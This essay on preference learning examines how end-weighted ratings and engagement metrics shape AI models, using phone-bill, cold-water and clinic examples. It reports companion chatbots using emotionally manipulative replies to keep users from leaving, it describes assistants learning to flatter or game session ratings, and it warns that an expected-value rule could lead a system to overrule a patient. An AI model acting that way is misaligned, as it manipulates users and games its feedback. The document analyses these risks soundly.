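Suppose a man uses assistant A to dispute one phone bill and assistant B to dispute another, and scores each reply from 0 to 10 as he reads it. A gives him sound answers for nine turns and finishes with a curt summary. B misreads the bill and repeats itself, then recovers near the end and closes with a clear recap and some warm encouragement. He gets the same refund from both disputes, so the refunds give no reason to prefer either assistant.

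| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 6, 8, 9 |
| Sum | 68 | 56 |
| Average | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Best moment and end (w = ½) | 6 | 9 |
| Worst moment and end (w = ½) | 5 | 6.5 |

A was better on each of the first eight turns. The man will rate A higher if his final rating follows the average, but he will rate B higher if it follows the peak-end rule, whether the peak is the best moment or the worst.

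Real ratings probably mix the two. Let e be the extra weight on the last reply:

rating = (1 − e) × average + e × last reply

B gets the higher rating whenever e is above about 0.23, so the ending can reverse the order without dominating the rating. With e at 0.25, for example, B scores 6.45 and A scores 6.35.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise this rating. With e at 0.25, improving one of the first nine replies by a point raises the rating by 0.075, while the same improvement to the last reply raises it by 0.325. Either change adds one point to the sum. Training will therefore favour improving the last reply until doing so is more than four times as hard as improving one of the others.

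To improve only the ending of a session, an assistant has to know which reply is the last, and users sometimes tell it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found these phrases in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. Without such a signal, an assistant could learn to write every reply as if it might be the last, with a recap and a kind word.

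The assistant could also gain by influencing when the session stops. If the conversation with A had ended after nine turns, its score for best moment and end would have risen from 6 to 7, though the man would have lost a reply worth 5 to him. B's muddle could have lasted another twenty turns without changing either of its peak-end scores.

Flattery is probably the easiest way to improve a closing reply, since it requires no knowledge of phone bills. De Freitas and colleagues mention the related problem of sycophancy, in which chatbots echo users' beliefs or flatter them because training on people's preferences rewards it. An end-weighted rating would add to that incentive by rewarding flattery most at the end of a session.

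### Honouring an ending preference and exploiting it

The man may really like a warm ending, and an assistant that gives him one isn't cheating. It respects his preference if he would choose that ending knowing how it made the rest of the conversation worse, but exploits the preference if it uses the ending to win a rating he would withdraw after seeing all ten scores.

The closing message could be identical in both cases, so only the other nine replies can distinguish them. If A kept its sound answers and ended with B's closing reply, the sum would rise from 68 to 72 and he would have nothing to complain about. If A gained the better ending but each earlier reply scored one point lower, perhaps because training had concentrated on endings, the sum would fall to 63, five points below the original.

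He might accept that. Simple desire-satisfaction theory would support the trade if he wants the finish more than what he loses, and informed-preference theory would support it if he still wants it after seeing the scores. But a high session rating isn't evidence that he accepted the trade, because he never saw the alternative.

Developers can check whether a system is exploiting session ratings by tracking them alongside turn-by-turn scores. If session ratings keep rising while the average turn score does not, the system has probably learned to exploit endings or the rating scale. Someone then needs to ask users what they value, because neither set of scores can establish that.

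Transport operators face the same issue. *Which Moments Matter?* suggests that they could improve remembered satisfaction disproportionately by fixing the worst moments of a journey or making its final part pleasant. Both changes also help passengers during the journey, though a pleasant ending helps only while it lasts. But an operator would be exploiting passengers if it improved the ending by letting the middle of the journey get more crowded, because they would hardly blame it for the crowding.

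### Holding people at the moment of farewell

A system optimized for good ratings has an incentive to end the session well, whereas optimizing for time spent creates an incentive to prolong it. De Freitas and colleagues studied the second incentive in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners and mostly make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising.

The researchers first tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. The test can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models picked them up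 in training, but Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid them.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. (The neutral reply had slightly different wording.)

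| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

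Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity explained part of it when the companion had one more thing to say, and anger led people to send more messages after all the manipulative replies. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

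A preference learner that treated extra messages as a sign of enjoyment would therefore wrongly infer that most of these people like the companion to interrupt their goodbyes, much as the summing learner inferred that people like cold water.

Ratings might not correct this. People who read the "one more thing" reply recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to want to quit. So a developer who combined time spent with a satisfaction score could train away the pleading and the grabbing but keep the "one more thing" reply. However, the readers saw only one exchange and never found out whether the "one more thing" was worth hearing, and a user who met the same trick every evening might be less forgiving.

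In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

### Waiting until the consequences are known

Another weakness of session ratings is that people give them before they know how things turned out. A shopper may rate an assistant highly for confidently recommending a television, then find at home that it lacks the one feature they asked for. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of what would plausibly follow from the advice before asking for their feedback. An assistant then gains less by making an outcome look better than it will be.

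In the phone-bill example, suppose that B's advice had been wrong and the company had refused the refund. The man would still have rated B above A at the end of the conversation. In this case, he would correct his rating with hindsight a week later, because it depended on a prediction that the refusal letter showed to be false.

In the original example, though, both assistants got him the refund, and he learns nothing new about B's third or seventh reply by waiting for the money to arrive. He still has to compare the two conversations from memory, and if he remembers mainly the worst moment and the ending of each, he will still prefer B. Showing him the consequences therefore doesn't fix the peak-end problem, which comes from how he weighs the past rather than from not knowing the future.

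Asking people for a rating after they learn the outcome may also just move the ending, since they are now rating a longer episode whose last event is the refund or the refusal. That event deserves a lot of weight because it was the point of the conversation. But if it gets even more weight for coming last, the rating will reward lucky assistants over careful ones.

The delay itself could help a little, since endings influence people most when they judge right away. A rating given weeks later may depend less on the ending, though that wouldn't make it a better record of the conversation. Simulating the consequences loses this small benefit because there is no real delay.

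### Asking during the session

The most direct remedy is to ask users to rate each reply as it comes. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues for turn-level feedback from the original users, because a score for the whole conversation can't show which replies satisfied them. In the phone-bill example, ten ratings would show that A was better.

Frequent questions during a session are a nuisance, and they can change the experience they are supposed to measure. Liu, Mao and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session. The order of events can therefore affect momentary ratings too, as Kahneman and colleagues think it should.

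Rating every reply also creates a new incentive to treat each reply as an ending and ignore its effect on later ones. A clarifying question might be rated 4 but raise the ratings of the next three replies from 5 to 8. An assistant that planned for the total rating would ask the question, but one trained to maximize each reply's rating alone would learn to give a pleasing guess instead.

Asking for a rating after one randomly chosen reply in each conversation reduces the burden. The ratings will average 6.8 for conversations like A's and 5.6 for those like B's, and about 30 conversations of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.3. Every reply has the same chance of selection, so improving the last one is worth no more than improving any other, provided the assistant can't predict which reply will be rated.

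A sample gives little information about any single conversation and will usually miss its worst moment. Sampling also estimates an average, which doesn't account for length. The developer can multiply the average by the number of turns to get a sum, but a longer session may be a worse one, as the search results show.

### Changing the question

Developers who can ask only once can still choose what to ask. Scharbert and colleagues compared three questions in their *European Journal of Personality* study of everyday well-being. For four weeks, participants reported how happy they felt four or five times a day. Afterwards, all of them said how happy they were in general, and some also answered one of two narrower questions. The researchers calculated how much each answer depended on the average of the momentary reports, the happiest report and the last one. The weights below are standardised,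 and an asterisk marks those unlikely to arise by chance (p < .05).

| Question | People | Average | Happiest moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 1,889 | .52* | .13* | .14* |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 411 | .47* | .02 | .10* |
| What was your average response to "I feel happy"? | 374 | .67* | .01 | .04 |

When the question explicitly asked for an average, the extra weight on the happiest and last moments almost disappeared. Fewer people answered that question, so small effects are harder to detect, but the estimates are also much smaller.

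The rewording didn't remove every distortion. When the researchers looked at whole weeks instead of single moments, the happiest week still had extra weight in people's estimates of their average (.21). Those estimates were also about a third of a standard deviation too high. The pattern differed for other feelings, such as stress, where the last moment had no effect on people's memories under any wording.

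An assistant could borrow the idea by asking "How good were the replies on average?" instead of "How satisfied are you?" A result about four weeks of happiness may not carry over to a ten-minute chat, but the change is easy to test. However, a person who values a good ending for itself could no longer express this in the answer. Like teaching clip raters to add up rewards, the question would remove a possible preference along with a possible error. Asking for both an average and an overall judgment would keep the two separate.

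A gap between the session rating and the turn ratings may, however, have a cause other than memory bias. *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* reports a study of 399 people who rated their feelings over a week. They gave higher ratings for the week as a whole than for its days on average. But when they rated each day again from memory at the end of the week, those ratings were lower than the ones they had given at the time. Exaggeration in memory therefore doesn't seem to explain the higher weekly ratings. People may use a scale differently when a question covers a longer period.

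### Using the peak-end rule to choose what to label

A third approach collects detailed ratings afterwards, but only for selected moments. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) applies it to video games. Researchers often ask players to watch a recording of their session and continuously mark how excited they were, which is tiring and takes at least as long as the game did. Based on the peak-end rule, Moon and colleagues thought a few turning points might contain most of the information.

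Their system uses the game's logs and images, along with facts about the player, to predict where excitement will rise or fall. It shows the player a clip of at least five seconds around each predicted high and low point, and the player labels only these clips. The system fills the gap between clips by extending the trend at the end of one in a straight line to the start of the next.

In a test with 25 people playing a two-minute shooting game, the method worked well only when players could preview each clip before labelling it. With previews, they reported less mental and physical effort than with full labelling and more confidence in their answers. Sixteen of the 25 liked this version best, while only two preferred the version without previews.

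Previews saved less time than hoped. The clips covered 68% of a session on average, so watching each one twice could take longer than labelling the whole session once. Previews save time only if the clips cover less than half the session, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions. Longer recordings with fewer turning points might save more time.

Moon and colleagues also checked how much the method loses. They took players' full records, kept only the parts the method would have selected, and filled in the rest. The reconstructed records matched the originals moderately well, with an agreement score of .67 (1 is perfect). Players noticed that the filled-in stretches looked too uniform, but most thought the overall shape was right.

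Those filled-in stretches are the weak point for a preference learner, because moments that have little influence on memory can still make up much of what the person went through. B's early replies, for example, were mediocre, fairly steady and easy to skip, and they are the reason its conversation was worse. A learner meant to correct for peak-end memory needs good evidence about such moments, but this method would fill them in with a straight line.

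## Asking the person: systems that defer to reflective endorsement

An AI system could have a perfect record of how every moment felt to a person and still not know whether that person wants a good ending for its own sake. The obvious remedy is to ask, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case for machines that do. His case is better at explaining why they should ask than which answer they should act on.

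### Why an uncertain machine asks

Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell points out that such a machine would never ask permission, because it is designed as if it had nothing more to learn about what people want. If someone sent it to a desert petrol station for coffee and the station had run out, it would set off for the nearest town, 250 miles away.

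Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about people's preferences and treats everything they do as evidence, including requests, silences and answers to questions. It would treat a request for coffee as evidence about a much larger set of preferences, so it would have a reason to come back and offer tea.

Asking is worthwhile if some possible answer would change what the machine does and the improvement outweighs the inconvenience to the person. For example, asking a patient how a procedure should end could help a lot if the machine assigns some probability to her valuing a gentle ending, but it would not help if the machine treats it as certain that she wants as little pain as possible.

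But the patient may give conflicting answers. At the most painful moment, she says to stop. An hour later, going by memory, she prefers the longer procedure, and when she sees both pain records she may switch back to the shorter one. The system's uncertainty about her preferences gives it a reason to collect all of these answers, but no rule for ranking them.

Russell offers part of a rule, which is to assume that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it. He suggests this when the interviewer raises Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Russell imagines that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but chose his moves so badly that he kept winning. He thinks this kind of story makes the word "preference" meaningless.

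For pain, this assumption favours the side-by-side comparison, since people can see with almost no calculation that the pain record 2-5-8-4 contains everything in 2-5-8 and more. Most people then choose less pain. The assumption helps less when someone sees both records and still picks the longer one, because the gentler ending may be what makes the choice obvious to that person.

### Russell on the two selves

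In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) discusses the cold-water experiment and Kahneman's distinction between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which looks back and chooses what to do next. Russell thinks Kahneman is undecided about which self should count. Kahneman says that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" about the cold water, but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want.

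Russell is more sympathetic to the remembering self. He argues that no law requires people to rank experiences by adding up the value of each moment, and that AI researchers first adopted the sum because it was mathematically convenient. Someone could prefer a sequence of pleasures worth 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 to one worth 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, although the second has the higher total. He also thinks that if a woman strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure favoured Coke.

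If a person prefers Pepsi because she misremembers the Coke as flat, someone could show her the readings from when she drank it and let her choose again. This might change her mind, and it wouldn't force anything on her.

Russell also suggests that the remembering self may judge an experience partly by what the memory of it will add to the rest of life. The memory of a wedding day or an afternoon picking blackberries can sustain someone through years of drudgery, and the remembering self is presumably the best judge of what it will remember. This is a good defence of some preferences about endings, but a poor one of the choice in the cold-water experiment. Nobody expects to draw comfort from remembering half a minute of slightly warmer water, and most of the subjects thought the longer trial had hurt less.

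### Rival measures of what users want

In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), Lyngs, Binns and colleagues use a fictional company meeting to explore which judgments should count. The company, Gamaface, makes software that guides three billion people all day. Its chief executive wants a single measure to optimise, and the staff disagree about what it should be.

Randy, a libertarian, would measure how much people engage with what the software offers. To catch addictions, he would also occasionally ask them to rate from 1 to 10 how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. Harald, who studies users, would minimise the regret users feel when they carefully review a timeline of what they did. Nichola, the ethicist, would rely on similar users with more experience of life, or on a "guru" of the user's choice, such as a philosopher or a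 religion.

Consider how each measure would treat a man who prefers the longer cold-water trial.

Randy's two signals conflict. The man chooses the longer trial, which counts as engagement, but if the software asked him during the last half-minute, he would presumably say that he'd rather stop. Even the momentary answers could mislead, depending on how the software combines them. If his approval depended only on his discomfort, the longer trial would get the better average, because its last half-minute is milder than the rest. The software would have to add up his disapproval over each trial, rather than average it, to favor the shorter one.

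Harald's measure depends on what the timeline shows. If it shows only "trial one" and "trial two", the man has to rely on memory and will probably regret the shorter trial more. If it includes his discomfort readings, he may regret the longer one. Nichola objects that regret is an imperfect guide, since someone might have regretted the alternative even more. That is less of a problem here, because the man has been through both trials.

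More experienced users wouldn't necessarily be wiser. In the noise experiment that Kahneman and colleagues described, people kept preferring the longer noise across ten decisions. Software that learned from them would recommend the longer noise to beginners. To be better guides, experienced users would need to have seen the records as well as lived through the episodes.

The man could let a guru settle the matter, but he would already have settled it himself by choosing the guru. If he chose Broome, the software would end the trial at 60 seconds and still let him leave a concert after the best piece.

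Lyngs and colleagues find few decisive arguments for any one measure, though they think clicks and time spent are clearly worse than the alternatives. They suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences. This respects disagreement about what matters, but assumes that people can tell which method represents them well.

### Telling, showing and giving reasons

Recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one agent a person's choices and another that person's instructions, then tested how well each agent predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

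The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so both kinds of information helped only modestly. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions, but two easy ones did worse. People also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom the pick made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

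This suggests asking about endings by offering a few revealing choices as well as requesting a general statement. But Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the agents predicted people's later choices. By that standard, an agent that saw a man choose the longer cold-water trial and correctly predicted that he would choose it again would succeed, even if the choice was a mistake. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what people say differs from what they choose.

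An agent that has both a person's written instructions and her past choices also needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A patient whose instructions conflict with her past choices could therefore get a different procedure depending on which company's model the clinic uses.

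Knowing a person's reasons could help resolve such conflicts. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ranking records what someone prefers but not why. They propose "thick" models of value, which include some structure for what counts as a value, how values support one another and what would make one value an improvement on another.

At the clinic, patients who value a gentle ending rank the options the same way as patients who value a better memory. A preference-learning system can predict which of them would still want the extra minute under a sedative only if it has stored the reasons for their ranking.

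Edelman and colleagues also warn that asking follow-up questions only defers the problem if the system has no account of what it is looking for. They describe interviews that ask people what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice, and that separate what people consider part of living well from what they want as a means to something else. If a patient says she wants a gentle ending so that she won't dread the next appointment, the ending is a means, and a better painkiller might serve her just as well. The approach is promising, but they acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical.

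People can also be wrong about their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, although it had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort a task required was the best predictor (a correlation of .597). People ranked effort close to urgency, so their rankings were less wrong than this contrast suggests. The stronger evidence is that they mentioned urgency in 66% of the accounts they gave afterwards, but in only 20% of the reasons they gave at the time. A preference-learning system should therefore ask for reasons close to the time of the choice and check them against further choices.

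### A procedure for asking about endings

Suppose a patient has had both versions of the clinic's procedure, 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4, and is due to have another. A system could ask her as follows:

1. Some days beforehand, it shows her both pain records as numbers and as bar charts in frames of the same width. It also gives the total, the worst minute and the last minute of each.
2. It asks which procedure she thinks contained more pain, and corrects her if she is wrong. It doesn't treat caring about the ending as an error.
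3. It asks her to choose between 8-5-2 and 2-5-8, which contain equal pain. It then asks which of her two earlier procedures she would want if a sedative were going to erase the memory, and what she values about the ending she prefers.
4. A week later, it asks her to choose again, with the options in a different order.
5. She decides which procedure to have, and can still ask the staff to stop at any point.

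The first three steps apply the tests of an informed preference: whether the choice rests on a false belief, what the person wants from the ending, and whether they keep the preference after considering all the pain. A patient who still wants the longer procedure after all three steps, even with the sedative, probably values the gentle ending itself.

The limit in the second step comes from *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which would let a system reduce factual errors that shape people's preferences but not correct moral disagreements. The system could correct someone's mistaken belief that the longer experience hurt less in total, but not their preference for a gentle ending, even if Broome would advise against it.

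The last step can produce a conflict if the patient chooses the extra minute in advance and then asks the staff to stop when the pain is at its worst. Russell recalls the legend of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas so that he could safely hear the Sirens. But a patient who has only ticked a box for the longer procedure has not explicitly told the staff to ignore her later pleas, so they should stop.

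### When a question is worth its cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when an assistant should ask a question. The assistant estimates how well it would do after hearing the answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting now. This differs from asking the question that would most reduce its uncertainty, because an answer can reveal a lot about the person but make no difference to the task.

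For an ending, the rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that the patient truly values the gentle ending, c the extra pain it involves, g what the ending is worth to her if she does value it, and k the cost of the question. Stopping at once scores 0. If she always answers correctly and the clinic does as she says, the expected values are:

add the ending without asking: pg − c

ask first: p(g − c) − k

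Asking is better than stopping if k is less than p(g − c), and better than adding the ending without asking if k is less than (1 − p)c. A question is therefore worth asking only if k is less than both amounts.

In the earlier clinic example, the extra minute adds 4 points of pain, and the gentle ending is worth 6 points to a patient who values it. The table shows the maximum value of asking the patient, in points of pain, if her answers are always right and if they are right 80% of the time.

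| Probability that she values the ending | Best choice without asking | Value of a question, answers always right | Value of a question, answers right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stop | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stop | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | Stop | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | Add the minute | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | Add the minute | 0.2 | 0 |

Asking is most valuable near a probability of two-thirds, where the clinic would otherwise be indifferent between stopping and adding the minute. Even there, a perfectly answered question is worth only 1.33 points. Asking at the worst moment would cancel that gain if it kept the patient at a pain level of 8 for ten seconds. Asking the same question a few days earlier takes a little of her attention, so timing matters more here than wording.

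One answer can also guide many decisions. If the probability is 0.1 and asking subtracts 1 point, a question isn't worthwhile for a single procedure, but it is for a patient facing six similar ones, provided her answer is reliable and doesn't change. Asking once and remembering the answer makes even more sense for a travel planner or chatbot that someone uses every week.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their rule on ambiguous questions and household planning. In the planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It even did better than an assistant that always asked. But a language model played a user whose intention stayed fixed throughout, so the tests didn't include people who change their minds or misremember.

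They also found that asking often brings no benefit when users can easily correct a mistake. The clinic could similarly begin the extra minute and stop as soon as the patient objects. If a patient who doesn't value the ending takes ten seconds to object, the loss is about 0.67 points instead of 4. If there is a one-half chance that the patient doesn't value the ending, the expected loss is about 0.33 points, so this would be better than asking if the question itself caused a larger loss. But a patient who does value the ending may also object, just to get relief.

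Corrections made afterwards are much less reliable. If the clinic adds a minute the patient didn't want, the milder ending may improve her memory enough that she doesn't complain. A system that learned from complaints would then count its guess as correct.

The calculation can also lead a system to overrule the person. If the system starts with a 10% probability that a patient values the ending, and patients' answers are right 80% of the time, her saying that she values it raises the probability to only about 31%. A system that maximised expected value would continue only above 67%, so it would stop despite her answer. The clinic therefore has to guarantee her right to decide separately from the calculation, for reasons such as her freedom and the risk that the system's probabilities are wrong.

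### Objections to deferring

One objection is that the remembering self does the reflecting. The patient is comfortable when they study the records, and their judgment during the worst minute of pain isn't counted. This problem is explicit in Kanwal and Tran's formal definition of reflective endorsement, which evaluates a whole trajectory by the preferences the person has at the end of it and requires their dissatisfaction at that point to stay below a set limit. Someone who judged the cold-water trials by peak and end would be more satisfied with the longer one, so the definition would favour it.

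Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would help if the period included the painful moments. The records also help by restoring information that memory lost. Neither guarantees that the person can imagine the pain vividly. A cold-water subject could put his hand back in the 15 °C water for five seconds before answering, but there is no equivalent for a colonoscopy, so some of this objection stands.

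The system may also shape the answer by asking. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct preferences partly through interaction, so asking about a preference can change it. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Edelman and colleagues add that when a user accepts an option the system suggested, the system may wrongly treat the suggestion as the user's own value.

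Some systems try to limit their influence on users. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant that helps people think through personal decisions while avoiding telling them what to do. *Compass* (2026) describes a social media feed that prompts people to reflect as they scroll, so they can react to actual posts instead of stating preferences in the abstract. Users made 73 of their 92 refinements directly in the feed, but they often wrote preferences in response to whatever had just appeared, so the choice of posts could influence what they wrote. Similarly, even a neutrally worded question about endings draws attention to them.

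A clinic can at least measure this effect. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system shifts people's preferences compared with a baseline. The clinic could ask half its patients about endings and the other half about something unrelated, then show both groups the same records and let them choose. If the first group chose the longer procedure much more often, the question would be creating some of the preference it was meant to detect. The baseline isn't neutral either, since patients not asked about endings may have overlooked something they care about, but the clinic would know how much patients' choices depended on the question.

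People's answers may also keep changing as they reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that shows people examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for their reactions. It then guesses which features matter to them, suggests others they might consider, and repeats the process until they confirm that their view is stable. In a study of 30 participants who judged respectful behaviour or dilemmas for self-driving cars, the system predicted their judgments 9 to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

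Blair and colleagues allowed only one round of reflection to save time, so the study doesn't show that the views were stable. Participants also labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from people adopting the features the system suggested, which would make their later judgments easier to predict.

When a patient's answers differ, it helps to know why. Russell distinguishes learning more about one's preferences from having them change. He has never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it and can't find out by thinking about it. A patient who has never had a gentle ending may be in the same position. If she changes her answer after trying one, she may have learned more about her preferences. But if her answer changes whenever the clinic swaps the charts, she probably has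 no settled view, and asking again is unlikely to produce one. The clinic should then tell her that her answers have varied and let her decide with both records in view.

The last objection is paternalism. Randy thinks it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires in favor of those they might have on reflection, and adds that most people don't want to be forced to reflect. He is right about overriding. It would be intolerable for a system to refuse to book the woman's trip to the coast until she had studied seven daily scores, and under simple desire-satisfaction theory it would have no authority to refuse.

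Offering her the scores is different from nudging her. Russell prefers tools that help people act on their own preferences, rather than nudges based on someone else's idea of a better life. He also suggests that machines learn how people are willing to have their minds changed. Some people would welcome a reminder of the five wet days, while others would rather keep their memories of the harbour.

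Informed-preference theory gives more weight to the answer a person gives on reflection, but it is a theory of what is good for her and doesn't by itself entitle anyone to impose that good on her. A patient who declines to look at the charts and asks for the longer procedure should be able to have it, as long as the clinic has told her plainly that it includes an extra minute of pain.
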